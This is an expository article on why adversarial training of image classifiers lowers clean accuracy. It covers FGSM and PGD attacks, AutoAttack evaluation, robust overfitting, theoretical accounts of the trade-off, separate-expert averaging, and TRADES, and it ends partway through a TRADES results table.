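# The trade-off between clean accuracy and robustness in adversarial training, and the training of separate experts to ease it

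## Adversarial training and the two accuracies it is judged by

Adversarial training teaches an image classifier to resist small hostile changes to its input. A program alters each training photograph to make the classifier fail, and the classifier learns from the altered version. The method works, but it usually lowers accuracy on unmodified images, so researchers report two figures for each network. Clean accuracy is the share of unmodified test images that the network classifies correctly. Robust accuracy is the share it still classifies correctly after a stated attack, with a stated limit on how far the attacker may change the image. Raising one tends to lower the other. One line of work, begun in 2023, tries to ease this trade-off by training a separate network for each goal and averaging their weights into a single model.

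### Adversarial examples and the attacker's budget

Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013) named the altered images adversarial examples in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*. They took an image, picked a wrong label, and searched for the smallest change that made a network give the image that label. They succeeded with every image on every network they studied, and the changes were hard to see. Such changes reduce accuracy far more than random noise does. On handwritten digits, random noise that left the digits barely readable to a person reduced accuracy to 51%, while adversarial changes with about a sixteenth of that spread reduced it to zero.

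Most experiments on the trade-off use one of three collections of labelled photographs. CIFAR-10 has colour pictures, 32 pixels by 32, in ten classes such as aeroplanes, cats and lorries. CIFAR-100 has pictures of the same size in a hundred classes. ImageNet, in its usual form, has much larger photographs in a thousand classes. Two families of network are also common. ResNet-18 is an 18-layer network with shortcut connections that carry a signal past some of its layers, and the version for CIFAR-10 has about 11 million adjustable weights. A WideResNet keeps the shortcuts but has wider layers. WideResNet-28-10 is 28 layers deep, with layers ten times the basic width.

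A CIFAR-10 picture consists of 3,072 numbers, one for each of three colours at each pixel. A computer stores each number as a level from 0 to 255, and researchers usually divide by 255 so that the values run from 0 to 1. The perturbation budget, ε, is the largest change the attacker may make, as measured by a chosen norm. The ℓ∞ norm is the largest change to any single number. An ℓ∞ budget of 8/255, the most common one for CIFAR-10, lets the attacker move every colour value at once by up to 8 levels in either direction, about 3% of the range. The ℓ2 norm is the straight-line length of the change, which is the square root of the sum of the squared changes. With an ℓ2 budget of 128/255, the attacker could move one colour value by 128 levels and leave the rest alone, or move all of them by a little over 2 levels each. Changing every value by the full 8/255 that the ℓ∞ budget allows gives an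 ℓ2 length of about 1.74, more than three times that ℓ2 budget, so a robust accuracy is hard to interpret without its norm and budget.

Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014) argued in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* that neural networks behave much like weighted sums of their inputs, so a change of 3% in each input can add up to a large effect. If a sum has n inputs and weights of average size m, an attacker who moves every input by ε in whichever direction raises the sum will increase it by ε × m × n. For a fixed ε, the total effect therefore grows with the number of inputs. For a CIFAR-10 picture at 8/255, the sum shifts by about 96m. Random noise of the same size raises some terms and lowers others, so the changes mostly cancel.

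This account also led to an attack that needs little computation. For a given image, the attack computes the gradient of the loss, which gives the direction each colour value must move to increase the network's error. It then moves every value by the full ε in that direction, using only the gradient's sign, not its size. Goodfellow and his co-authors named this one-step attack the fast gradient sign method (FGSM).

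### Training against the worst case

Ordinary training looks for weights θ that make the average loss L(θ, x, y) small over images x with correct labels y. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, put an attacker inside that average:

min over θ of E₍ₓ,ᵧ₎ [ max over ‖δ‖∞ ≤ ε of L(θ, x + δ, y) ]

For each image, the inner maximum gives the loss under the permitted change δ that raises it most. The outer minimum is taken over the network's weights, to make this worst-case loss as low as possible on average over the data. The attacker can also leave the image unchanged (δ = 0), so the worst-case loss can never be smaller than the clean loss, and robust accuracy can never exceed clean accuracy if the attack finds the worst case. The formula has no separate term for clean images, so a network can lower its training loss on an image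 only by lowering the highest loss across all permitted changes to it.

Nobody can solve the inner problem exactly for a deep network. Mądry's group approximated it with projected gradient descent (PGD), which in effect repeats the fast gradient sign method in smaller steps:

1. Start at a random point within the budget, by adding to each colour value a random amount between −ε and ε.
2. Compute the gradient of the loss with respect to the current image, and move each value by a fixed step α in the direction of the gradient's sign.
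3. Project: pull any value that now lies more than ε from the original back to that limit, and any value outside the valid range back into it.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 a fixed number of times.

Suppose one colour value is 100, the budget is 8 levels and each step is 2 levels. The value must stay between 92 and 108. If the random start puts it at 103 and the gradient keeps pointing upwards, it moves to 105, then 107, then 109, which the projection cuts back to 108. A tester can also run the attack from several random starts and keep the most damaging outcome for each image. *Geometry Is Not Robustness* (Durgule, 2026) does this with 20 steps and three restarts.

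Training alternates between the two problems. For each batch of images, the program runs PGD against the current network, then updates the weights on the altered images as if they were ordinary data. By Danskin's theorem, this update lowers the worst-case loss if the loss is smooth and the attack finds the true maximum. Neither condition holds for real networks, but Mądry and colleagues found that the loss on attacked images still fell steadily. On CIFAR-10, they used 7 steps of 2 levels each within a budget of 8 levels. Their widened ResNet reached 95.2% clean accuracy after ordinary training. After adversarial training, it reached 87.3% clean accuracy and 45.8% accuracy under a 20-step PGD attack.

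Seven attack steps add seven gradient computations to each weight update, so training takes roughly eight times as much computation. *SORA* (Teymourian, Moslemi and colleagues, 2026) describes adversarial training as still a leading defence, but one whose computational demands severely limit its use with large networks and datasets. Training against a one-step attack takes much less computation but can fail abruptly, within a few epochs (passes through the training data), which is known as catastrophic overfitting. Accuracy under FGSM rises sharply, sometimes past clean accuracy, while accuracy under PGD drops to nearly zero.

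### Why AutoAttack replaced PGD as the test

Accuracy under any one attack is only an upper bound on true robustness, because a better attack might succeed on images where that one failed. Mądry and colleagues had some reason to trust PGD, since they ran it from 100,000 random starts on each of several images and the final losses clustered tightly, with no outliers. They conjectured that no other gradient-based attack would do much better. The attack's settings still matter, though. The same network kept 50.0% accuracy against 7 steps of PGD, which is higher than its 20-step figure.

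The conjecture did not hold reliably for other people's defences. *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks* (Croce and Hein, 2020) gives three reasons. First, PGD uses a fixed step size, and its success depends heavily on the size chosen. Second, it usually tries to maximise the cross-entropy loss, whose gradient shrinks towards zero when the network is almost certain of its answer. A computer may round that gradient to exactly zero, leaving the attack with no direction to follow. Multiplying all of a network's output scores by a large constant is enough to cause this, without changing any of the network's decisions. Third, most authors tested only with PGD or weaker versions of it.

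AutoAttack runs four attacks with fixed settings. Two are versions of PGD that halve the step size when progress stalls. One of them maximizes the usual cross-entropy loss, and the other maximizes a ratio of differences between output scores, which does not change when the scores are rescaled. The third attack, FAB, searches for the smallest change to the image that alters the model's decision. The fourth, Square Attack, tries random changes and uses no gradients, so a defence cannot stop it by hiding them. An image counts as correctly classified only if all four attacks fail on it.

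Using varied attacks matters in practice. One CIFAR-10 network in their study, with 81.30% clean accuracy, appeared to have 79.67% robust accuracy under the improved PGD on cross-entropy loss, but had 40.22% under all four attacks. Across 49 published models, AutoAttack gave a lower robust accuracy than originally reported in every case but one, where the difference was 0.03 points. The drop exceeded 10 points for 13 models, and 30 points for 8 of those. Plain adversarial training held up fairly well, as the robust accuracy of the network from Mądry's group fell from a reported 47.04% to 44.04%.

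AutoAttack has since become the standard. Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues (2020) use it to rank models on their public leaderboard, *RobustBench*, and invite outsiders to submit attacks tailored to a particular defence as a further check. Scionis, Melis and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Frontiers*, argue that a single perturbation budget is too narrow a basis for a ranking, because one network may lead at 8/255 and trail at a larger budget. When they moved the ℓ2 budget away from the leaderboard's value, 17 CIFAR-10 defences shifted by five places or more. Their sets of attacks also matched or beat AutoAttack on most of the defences they tried, so robust accuracies measured with AutoAttack are probably still somewhat too high.

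### Robust overfitting

During adversarial training, robust accuracy on unseen images can peak and then fall, which affects nearly every comparison of methods. In ordinary deep learning, accuracy on unseen images tends to keep improving, so people train for as long as they can. Rice, Wong and Kolter (2020) named the decline robust overfitting in *Overfitting in adversarially robust deep learning*. In their CIFAR-10 run, robust accuracy peaked at 56.8% shortly after the first scheduled cut in the learning rate (the size of each weight update). It then fell to 48.6% by the end of training, even as the loss on attacked training images kept falling. They also saw robust overfitting on CIFAR-100 and ImageNet, where one network's robust accuracy fell from a peak of 37.3% to 14.5% by the end of training.

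Larger networks raised robust accuracy throughout training but did not remove the decline. Early stopping worked best among the simple remedies. It measures robust accuracy on 1,000 held-out training images as training proceeds and keeps the weights that scored highest. With early stopping, plain PGD training performed as well as nearly all the more elaborate methods published since, so some of the reported progress had come from the choice of stopping point. *Toward Understanding Adversarial Distillation* (2026) still lists robust overfitting as a central failure of adversarial training, one that early stopping and weight averaging only partly relieve.

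### The trade-off in five networks

Hou and Liu (2026), in *Towards One-for-All Robustness Across a Continuum of Threat Levels*, show the trade-off clearly. They trained five ResNet-18 models on CIFAR-10, identical except for the ℓ∞ budget used in training, as baselines for a single network that takes the budget as an extra input. They tested each model at all five budgets with 20-step PGD. The figures are percentages of test images classified correctly.

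| Training budget | Clean images | Attack at 1/255 | Attack at 2/255 | Attack at 4/255 | Attack at 8/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (ordinary training) | 95.09 | 57.86 | 8.94 | 0.14 | 0.00 |
| 1/255 | 93.09 | 86.80 | 76.80 | 51.01 | 20.50 |
| 2/255 | 91.11 | 85.81 | 79.28 | 61.39 | 28.68 |
| 4/255 | 88.51 | 83.92 | 78.61 | 65.51 | 36.57 |
| 8/255 | 84.07 | 80.27 | 75.82 | 65.71 | 43.10 |

Clean accuracy falls with every increase in the training budget, from 95.09% to 84.07%, while accuracy under the strongest attack rises from 0% to 43.10%. Each model outperforms the others at or near the attack budget it was trained for. The exception is the attack at 4/255, where the model trained at 8/255 leads by 0.2 points. Getting the best accuracy on clean images and at every attack strength would require keeping four networks and knowing in advance how strongly each image had been attacked.

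As the perturbation budget used in training grows, each point of clean accuracy lost brings a smaller gain in robustness. Moving from ordinary training to a budget of 1/255 lowers clean accuracy by 2.00 points and raises accuracy under attack at 8/255 by 20.50 points, about ten times as much. Moving from 4/255 to 8/255 lowers clean accuracy by 4.44 points and raises robust accuracy by 6.53. Under AutoAttack, which cuts the 8/255 model's robust accuracy from 43.10% to 31.29%, this last step gains only 4.51 points, barely more than the loss in clean accuracy.

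These networks are better evidence of how the two accuracies trade off than of the best values attainable. Rice and colleagues got 53.1% accuracy under PGD at 8/255, ten points more, with an early-stopped network of nearly the same design. Hou and Liu train for 200 epochs and cut the learning rate at epochs 100 and 150, as in the run where robust overfitting first showed up, so overfitting may well explain part of the gap.

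The same pattern holds elsewhere in their results. With WideResNet-28-10 on CIFAR-10, adversarial training at 8/255 lowers clean accuracy from 95.37% to 86.40% and yields 45.09% accuracy under PGD at that budget. The trade-off is worse on CIFAR-100, where the ResNet-18 drops from 75.42% to 55.62% on clean images and reaches 20.10% under attack, losing almost exactly one point of clean accuracy for each point of robust accuracy it gains.

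## Why accuracy and robustness can conflict

In Hou and Liu's five networks, clean accuracy fell each time the training budget grew, and researchers disagree about whether it had to. Some argue that accurate and robust classifiers rely on different properties of an image, so no training method can maximize both accuracy and robustness. Others blame a shortage of training images, weak training methods, or the target that adversarial training sets. Training a separate network for each goal might remove the loss of accuracy, but only if that loss comes from the training method rather than from the images themselves.

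The pattern also appears among networks trained without adversarial training. *Is Robustness the Cost of Accuracy?* (2018) compared 18 ImageNet classifiers and found that smaller changes to an image generally fooled the more accurate ones. The size of the change needed fell roughly linearly with the logarithm of the error rate. This comparison cannot identify the cause because the networks differed in many ways.

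### Predictive features that an attacker can reverse

Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues (2018), in *Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy*, proved that the two goals conflict in a simple artificial problem. Each example has a label y, which is +1 or −1 with equal chance, and d + 1 features, the numbers from which a classifier must work out the label:

- One reliable feature equals y with probability p, and −y otherwise.
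- Each of the d weak features comes from a bell curve with mean ηy and standard deviation 1, where η is small.

With p = 0.95, d = 10,000 and η = 3/√d = 0.03, a classifier that uses only the reliable feature is right 95% of the time, and one that uses a single weak feature is right about 51.2% of the time. But averaging all 10,000 weak features cancels most of their noise. The average still has mean 0.03y, while its standard deviation falls to 1/√d = 0.01. Its mean is therefore three standard deviations from zero on the correct side, and its sign matches the label 99.87% of the time.

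An attacker with an ℓ∞ budget of ε = 2η = 0.06 can subtract 0.06y from every weak feature. Each then has mean −0.03y, as if the example belonged to the other class, and their average has the right sign only 0.13% of the time. The same budget hardly affects the reliable feature, whose size is 1. Goodfellow and colleagues described the same accumulation of small effects in weighted sums, but here the attack disturbs the features that made the classifier accurate.

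The conflict holds for every classifier, and the proof is short. Consider an attacked example of class +1 whose reliable feature is correct. Its reliable feature is +1 and its weak features centre on −η. An unattacked example of class −1 with a misleading reliable feature looks exactly the same. No classifier can tell the two apart, so it labels the attacked example correctly exactly as often as it gets the unattacked one wrong. Write e₁ for the clean error rate on examples with a correct reliable feature, and e₂ for the rate on examples with a misleading one. Then:

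clean error = p·e₁ + (1 − p)·e₂

robust accuracy = p·e₂ + (1 − p)·e₁

Suppose the clean error is at most δ. Since p is above one half, robust accuracy is highest when all the clean errors fall on examples with a misleading reliable feature, which means e₁ = 0 and e₂ = δ/(1 − p). Robust accuracy is therefore at most δp/(1 − p). For p = 0.95 and 99% clean accuracy (δ = 1%), the limit is 0.01 × 0.95/0.05 = 19%. At 96% clean accuracy the limit rises to 76%, and at 95% it reaches 95%, which the reliable feature achieves by itself. Tsipras and colleagues also proved that adversarial training of a standard kind of linear classifier makes it rely on that feature alone. The classifier then loses nearly five points of clean accuracy, and more data would not help, because the limit holds even when the distribution is known exactly.

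Similar theoretical results hold in other settings. *Adversarially Trained Linear Transformers Are Optimal Robust In-Context Learners for Gaussian Mixtures* (2026) studies simplified networks that classify a new point using labelled examples in their input. With unlimited data, adversarial training with any perturbation budget above zero leaves their clean error a constant amount above the lowest possible, except in one special case. But these results apply to particular distributions, and *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) states even the general theorem only for some distributions, in which a robust classifier must ignore useful weak features. Experiments are needed to determine whether photographs resemble these distributions.

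Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, looked for such features in CIFAR-10. They call a feature useful if it correlates with the label on average, and non-robust if an attacker within the budget can destroy or reverse that correlation. To isolate these features, they picked a class at random for each training image, altered the image slightly until an ordinary network assigned it to that class, and relabelled it as that class. The resulting images look mislabelled to a person, who might see a frog labelled as a lorry. Yet a new network trained on them correctly classified 63.3% of the unmodified test images, compared with 95.3% for a network trained on the original data.

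Some visible features might have correlated with the new labels, so they ran a stricter version of the experiment. A fixed rule replaced each class label with another, so that everything a person can see in the image pointed to the wrong answer. Test accuracy was still 43.7%, compared with 10% for guessing. They also rebuilt each image from the features that an adversarially trained network used, and ordinary training on those images produced a fairly robust network.

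These experiments are good evidence that CIFAR-10 contains fragile patterns that help classify unseen images, and that ordinary networks use them. They do not show that high accuracy requires such patterns. Ilyas and colleagues point out that in some very similar problems, a perfectly accurate and perfectly robust classifier exists, but ordinary training fails to find it.

### Too few training images

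Raghunathan, Xie and colleagues (2020) argue against an inherent conflict between accuracy and robustness in *Understanding and Mitigating the Tradeoff Between Robustness and Accuracy*. People recognise attacked images without difficulty, which suggests that a classifier of photographs can be both accurate and robust. Tsipras's group had already countered that people score lower than networks on some benchmarks, perhaps because networks use fragile patterns that people ignore. If an accurate and robust classifier does exist, adversarial training may fail to find it because of a lack of data.

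Schmidt, Santurkar and colleagues (2018), in *Adversarially Robust Generalization Requires More Data*, measured how much more data robustness needs in a problem with two classes of points in d dimensions. The classes are identical round Gaussian clouds centred on θ* and −θ*, where θ* is an unknown vector. The entries of θ* are about 1 in size, and the noise in each coordinate has a standard deviation σ of up to a small constant times d^¼, so for large d the noise in any one coordinate can be much larger than the signal.

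A single labelled example is nevertheless enough for 99% clean accuracy. The classifier multiplies the example by its label to get its weights, which equal θ* plus noise. When it scores a new point, the contributions from θ* add up to about d, while the noise terms mostly cancel. An attacker can prevent this cancellation by moving every coordinate by ε against the sign of its weight, which lowers the score by ε times the sum of the absolute weights, or roughly ε × d × σ. Once ε exceeds about d^−¼, this reduction is larger than the contribution from θ*. Averaging n examples divides the noise in each weight by √n, so the contribution from θ* remains larger when n is greater than about ε²σ², which is on the order of ε²√d.

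The theorems agree with this rough calculation. A constant times ε²√d examples is enough for 99% robust accuracy when the budget ε is at most ¼. With fewer than about ε²√d/log d examples, no learning algorithm does much better than guessing. The best estimate of each class centre then lies within ε of zero in every coordinate, so the attacker can make the two classes indistinguishable given the available data. For a fixed budget, robustness therefore needs about √d times as much data as clean accuracy, up to constants and a logarithmic factor. For a CIFAR-10 image, which has 3,072 values, √d is about 55.

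The amount of extra training data that robustness requires depends heavily on the kind of data. If every feature is either +1 or −1, a classifier can undo any attack smaller than 1 by rounding, so one example is again enough. This may be why robustness is comparatively easy on MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits in nearly pure black and white. Rounding helped there in practice but made no significant difference on CIFAR-10. Schmidt and colleagues found signs of a data shortage on CIFAR-10, where one network fully fitted its attacked training images but had only 47% robust accuracy on test images, about 50 points lower than on the training images.

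These results explain why robust accuracy is hard to achieve, but not why clean accuracy should fall. In the Gaussian problem, more examples improve both. Raghunathan and colleagues showed that extra training data, even with perfectly correct answers, can make a model worse on clean inputs. They studied linear regression with more adjustable weights than examples. Many solutions then fit the data exactly, and training picks the one with the smallest sum of squared weights.

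A small example shows how adding correct training data can increase error. Suppose the true answer is a weighted sum of three inputs with weights (1, 0, 1), and the only training example is (0, 0, 1), with answer 1. The smallest weights that fit are (0, 0, 1), which are wrong about the first input. Adding the example (1, 1, 0), with its correct answer of 1, changes the smallest weights that fit to (½, ½, 1). The first weight is now closer to its true value, but the second, which was correct, is off by a half. If the second input varies much more than the first in real use, with a mean square of 7 rather than 1, the expected squared error rises from 1 to ¼ × 1 + ¼ × 7 = 2. This increase disappears when there are enough examples to determine every weight.

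Adversarial training also adds correctly labelled examples clustered around existing ones, so a network may suffer in the same way. On CIFAR-10, Raghunathan and colleagues found that the gap in clean error between adversarial and ordinary training narrowed as they used more labelled images. By contrast, Tsipras and colleagues had earlier found that adversarial training sometimes improved clean accuracy when data were scarce, most clearly on MNIST, but reduced it as the training set grew. The two findings may describe different parts of the same curve. Raghunathan's group cites a proof by Min and colleagues that, for weak attackers, the gap can first widen and then close as data increase. CIFAR-10 has only 50,000 training images, too few to show whether the gap reaches zero.

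Another test is robust self-training, in which an ordinary network labels extra images and a second network then trains on all the images, both clean and attacked. Raghunathan's group proved that, for linear regression without noise, this eliminates the increase in clean error. On CIFAR-10, with 500,000 extra images, it gave 91.8% clean accuracy and 58.5% accuracy under PGD attack, compared with 87.3% and 45.8% for plain adversarial training. An ordinary network given the same extra images reached 96.4% clean accuracy, a gap of 4.6 points, down from 7.9 without the extra images. Mądry's group published the baseline figures in 2017, so better training may account for some of the improvement.

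*On the tradeoff between robustness and geometric accuracy in adversarial training* (2026) recounts another possible explanation, Nakkiran's proposal that robustness conflicts with simplicity, so clean accuracy falls when the available classifiers are not complex enough. Raghunathan and colleagues doubt that this explains the loss in deep networks, which are flexible enough to fit even randomly labelled images.

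### The distance between classes in real photographs

Yang, Rashtchian and colleagues (2020), in *A Closer Look at Accuracy vs. Robustness*, tried to determine whether a robust and accurate classifier exists. For each image, they measured the ℓ∞ distance to the nearest image with a different label. If two classes are more than 2ε apart, an attacker with budget ε cannot move an image from each class to the same point. They did this for MNIST, CIFAR-10, SVHN (photographs of house numbers) and Restricted ImageNet, which merges some ImageNet classes into a few broad groups. The figures below use a scale where colour values run from 0 to 1, and exclude a handful of duplicates and very noisy images.

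| Collection | Smallest distance between training images of different classes | Smallest distance from a test image to a training image of another class | Usual budget ε | Training distance as a multiple of ε |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SVHN | 0.094 | 0.110 | 0.031 | 3.0 |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.212 | 0.220 | 0.031 | 6.8 |
| MNIST | 0.737 | 0.812 | 0.1 | 7.4 |
| Restricted ImageNet | 0.180 | 0.224 | 0.005 | 36 |

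In CIFAR-10, the two closest training images from different classes differ by 54 levels out of 255 in at least one colour value. An attacker who can change each colour value by up to 8 levels could reduce that difference by at most 16, even by altering both images.

They then proved that such separation is enough for a classifier to be both accurate and robust. Suppose all classes lie at least 2r apart, and a classifier assigns each image to the nearest class. An attacker who moves an image by less than r leaves it less than r from its own class and more than r from every other, so the answer stays correct. This classifier is based on a function that changes at a limited rate around each image, a property called local Lipschitzness. The theorem does not apply to the Tsipras model, whose classes overlap because its bell curves have no outer limit. The bound in that model also holds only when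 the attacker's budget is at least as large as the distance between the class averages of the weak features, whereas usual budgets are far smaller than the distances in the table. Yang and colleagues conclude that the trade-off in image classification is not intrinsic.

The measurement is weaker evidence than it seems. In a sample of 50,000 examples from the Tsipras model with the numbers used above, any two examples from different classes would almost certainly differ by more than 4 in at least one of the 10,000 weak features, over 60 times the budget of 0.06. The sample would easily pass the separation test, although no classifier can be both accurate and robust on fresh examples from that model. In high dimensions, points tend to lie far apart whether or not their classes overlap. Yang's group accepts that its theorem concerns the whole distribution while its measurements concern a sample,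 and argues that near-overlaps must at least be too rare to appear in the test sets. But constructing the classifier in the proof requires knowing where each class lies, and 50,000 images are not enough to determine that.

Their account of what goes wrong in training has firmer support. They attribute the trade-off to training methods that either fail to make the network smooth around each image or generalise badly to unseen images. Their adversarially trained CIFAR-10 network classified 99.84% of clean training images correctly but only 83.51% of clean test images. This gap was 16 points, compared with 6 for ordinary training, and it widened to about 50 when the images were attacked. Dropout, which switches off random parts of the network during training to discourage memorisation, narrowed the gaps. With TRADES, a variant of adversarial training, dropout raised robust accuracy on CIFAR-10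 from 48.58% to 52.32% and clean accuracy from 84.46% to 84.69%, which was still 9 points below ordinary training. On SVHN, dropout raised both accuracies substantially, and the best clean accuracy among the robust networks was within 1.5 points of the ordinarily trained network's.

The trade-off could come from a lack of data even if accuracy and robustness don't inherently conflict. A robust and accurate classifier of photographs may exist, but adversarial training may fail to find it because 50,000 images are too few to identify it.

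### A target that may be wrong

The formula for adversarial training may be one cause of the conflict, since it rewards a network for giving nearly the same answer for every perturbation within the budget. Zhang, Xing and colleagues (2019), in *Theoretically Principled Trade-off between Robustness and Accuracy*, split robust error into clean error and boundary error, the share of images that the network classifies correctly but that an attacker could get misclassified. *On the tradeoff between robustness and geometric accuracy in adversarial training* uses a related result, that adversarial training is equivalent to ordinary training plus a penalty called a nonlocal total variation. Roughly, the penalty grows with how much the classifier's answer changes over distances up to ε.

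*Robustness and Accuracy Could Be Reconcilable by (Proper) Definition* (Pang, Lin and colleagues, 2022) argues that this goes too far. A classifier outputs a probability for each class, and the true probabilities vary from image to image. Suppose a picture has a 90% chance of showing a cat, and a permitted change makes it slightly more dog-like, so that the true chance becomes 80%. The usual robust error compares the network's output on the changed picture with the original 90%, so it penalises a network that correctly outputs 80%. The true probabilities therefore do not minimise this error, and a network that does minimise it is too smooth.

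Their alternative, the self-consistent robust error (SCORE), compares the output on each changed picture with the true probabilities for that changed picture. The true probabilities then give an error of zero, so perfect knowledge of the data would satisfy both goals. Nobody knows the true probabilities for real images, so Pang's group related the new error to the usual one. If both use a proper distance between sets of probabilities, they obey:

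|usual error − C| ≤ SCORE ≤ usual error + C

Here C is the largest change in the true probabilities within the budget, averaged over images. Lowering the usual error at first lowers SCORE too, but once the usual error falls below C, lowering it further raises the minimum possible SCORE. In a one-dimensional example with C at about 0.12, SCORE began to rise when the usual error fell to about that value. Pang and colleagues suggest that this explains robust overfitting and why early stopping helps.

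The practical gains were modest. Training directly on most plain distances worked badly, so they replaced the usual loss with a squared error, which has a similar guarantee. With plain adversarial training of a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10, the best version raised AutoAttack accuracy from 48.39% to 49.63% and left clean accuracy almost unchanged at 82.80%. With TRADES, it raised clean accuracy from 81.47% to 83.75% and AutoAttack accuracy from 49.14% to 49.57%. They acknowledge that a trade-off persists when data are limited.

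The new definition also does not remove the conflict in the Tsipras model, where an attacked example really does resemble the other class. A classifier that follows the true probabilities in that model has an ideal SCORE but still mislabels almost every attacked example. The redefinition can improve training only where the correct label stays the same throughout the perturbation budget. Pang's group assumes this when measuring robust accuracy, and the assumption is reasonable for photographs at 8/255.

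Other researchers have studied which images adversarial training should alter, and by how much. Methods differ in how they treat boundary samples, the images that a network only just classifies correctly. Some give them more weight, and others attack them more gently. Wang, Ye and colleagues (2026), in *Robust Alignment*, tested the importance of these samples with a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10. They counted an image as a boundary sample if an attack of 0.8/255, a tenth of the usual budget, could make the network misclassify it. During training, they reduced the attack on these images to that threshold or to zero, and kept the full attack on the rest.

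Weakening the attack on boundary samples hardly changed robust accuracy, and clean accuracy improved when the attack was suitably small. Weakening the attack on all the other images instead made robust accuracy fall sharply. Full-strength attacks on boundary samples therefore seem to reduce clean accuracy and add almost no robustness.

Wang and colleagues attribute this to a mismatch between the images and the network's internal representation of them. In their view, fully attacked boundary samples contain no pattern that the network can learn, so they only make the decision boundary more jagged. Their proposed goal, Robust Alignment, is that the internal representation should change in proportion to the image. If an attack changes the image by Δ, then a fraction μ of that attack should produce a fraction μ of the change in every layer:

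h(x + μΔ) − h(x) = μ · [h(x + Δ) − h(x)], for every μ between 0 and 1

The network may thus respond to a change without changing its final label, an idea similar to Pang's objection to excessive smoothness. To encourage this, their training method weakens the attack on boundary samples and penalizes inconsistent predictions on blends of attacked images. They report better combinations of clean and robust accuracy than earlier methods.

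The boundary-sample result also has a simpler explanation. If an attack of 0.8 levels changes the network's prediction for an image, the network is unlikely to classify that image correctly under an attack of 8 levels. The image would add almost nothing to robust accuracy however the network trained on it, and fitting its attacked versions would distort the boundary without any benefit. Under either explanation, part of the usual loss of clean accuracy looks avoidable, because it comes from training the network to resist attacks that it cannot resist.

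### What to expect from separate experts

Suppose one expert trains only on clean images and another only on attacked ones, and a weighted average of their weights gives the final classifier. If the conflict is inherent, each expert can excel at its own task, but the average is still one classifier subject to the bound. In the Tsipras model, suppose the clean expert averages the weak features, with its weights scaled to length 1, and the robust expert uses only the reliable feature. Giving the robust expert half the weight yields 99.9% clean accuracy and 2.2% accuracy under the attack on the weak features. A share of 0.75 yields 97.5% and 47.5%, and a share of 0.9 yields 95% for both. All three results lie on or very close to the bound. Averaging here selects a point on the trade-off frontier, the set of accuracy pairs where neither can rise unless the other falls, but cannot go beyond it.

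There is more room for improvement when the conflict comes from a shortage of data. In the earlier three-input regression, giving a quarter of the weight to the solution that fits the extra example produces the average (⅛, ⅛, 1). Its expected squared error is 0.875, lower than either solution's. But it predicts ¼ for the extra example instead of 1, so it loses most of what was learned from that example. Averaging should therefore recover clean accuracy in this case, possibly with some loss of robustness. The robust expert would still overfit, since separate training adds no new images.

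If Yang's group is right that poor generalisation causes the trade-off, separate experts should help to the extent that they narrow the gap between training and test accuracy. Each expert could have its own dropout or learning rate, and clean and robust accuracy could rise together. But adjusting these settings might help a single network as much, so a fair comparison would have to adjust them for both.

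A badly chosen target would remain a problem for the robust expert, which trains on fully attacked boundary samples using the usual robust error. Replacing that expert's loss should therefore improve results beyond the gain from separation. The clean expert would offset some of the damage because it learns from the unperturbed boundary samples.

The experts cannot simply occupy different parts of one network. Wang, Ding and Wang (2026), in *Sparse Fine-Tuning for Parameter-Efficient Adversarial Training*, found that 5% of the weights in one large network received 67.7% of the total gradient during adversarial training on CIFAR-10. Setting those weights to zero cut robust accuracy from 43.60% to 3.70% and clean accuracy from 85.04% to 29.82%. Removing a random 5% lowered each by only about 3 to 4 points. The weights that matter most for robustness evidently matter for clean images too, so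 two experts are likely to need different values for many of the same weights.

A single network can already trade clean accuracy against robust accuracy. When Tsipras and colleagues made half of each CIFAR-10 training batch clean, clean accuracy rose from 79.57% to 84.72% and robust accuracy at 8/255 fell from 41.93% to 37.56%. Separate experts would have to achieve a better trade-off than this to show that separation itself helps.

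## Training one network on both losses

Tsipras and colleagues put clean and attacked images in the same batch, which is the simplest way to train one network for both goals. This is a case of joint training, which minimises a weighted sum of two losses:

(1 − β) × clean loss + β × adversarial loss

The clean loss measures the network's error on the original images, and the adversarial loss measures its error on attacked copies. Setting β = 0 leaves only the clean loss, which is ordinary training, while β = 1 leaves only the adversarial loss, which is the standard adversarial training of Mądry's group. Setting β = ½ gives the half-and-half loss that Goodfellow's group used in 2014. *Generalist* (Wang and Wang, 2023) compared the three settings with a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10. As β rose from 0 to ½ to 1, clean accuracy fell from 93.04% to 87.84% to 84.32%, while accuracy under AutoAttack at 8/255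 rose from 0% to 40.06% to 44.37%.

### TRADES

Zhang and colleagues derived a different second term from their split of robust error into clean error and boundary error. Leaving an image alone counts as a permitted change, so every clean error is also a robust error. All other robust errors are boundary errors, so the two parts add up exactly:

robust error = clean error + boundary error

Training cannot minimise these counts directly, because a count has no useful gradient. TRADES, the method that Zhang's group built on the split, replaces each count with a smooth loss. In the notation of later papers, it minimises:

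cross-entropy(f(x), y) + λ × max over ‖δ‖∞ ≤ ε of KL(f(x) ‖ f(x + δ))

Here f(x) is the set of class probabilities that the network gives for image x. KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far one set of probabilities is from another and is zero when they match. Zhang and colleagues write 1/λ for the weight that others call λ. The second term does not contain the label y, so it pushes the output on an attacked image towards the output on the original image, whereas standard adversarial training pushes it towards the correct label. PGD now searches for the change to the image that alters the output most. It has to start from a slightly altered image, because the divergence and its gradient are both zero at the original.

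An example from the same paper shows what λ does. The data are points spread evenly along a line from 0 to 1, and the correct label alternates between two classes every ε. A classifier that labels every segment correctly has no clean error, but it has a robust error of 100% because an attacker can move every point into a neighbouring segment. A classifier that always predicts the same class has a clean error and a robust error of 50%. TRADES tends towards the first classifier as λ approaches zero and towards the second as λ grows.

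### The price of clean accuracy under TRADES

Zhang and colleagues varied λ for a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 and measured robust accuracy with 20-step PGD at a budget of 0.031, or about 8/255. These are some of their results, in per cent:

| λ | Clean accuracy | Accuracy under PGD |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 81.72 | 50.64 |
| 2 | 85.22 | 48.22 |
| 1 | 87.01 | 44.68 |
| 0.4 | 87.91 | 41.50 |
| 0.2 | 89.56 | 37.71 |
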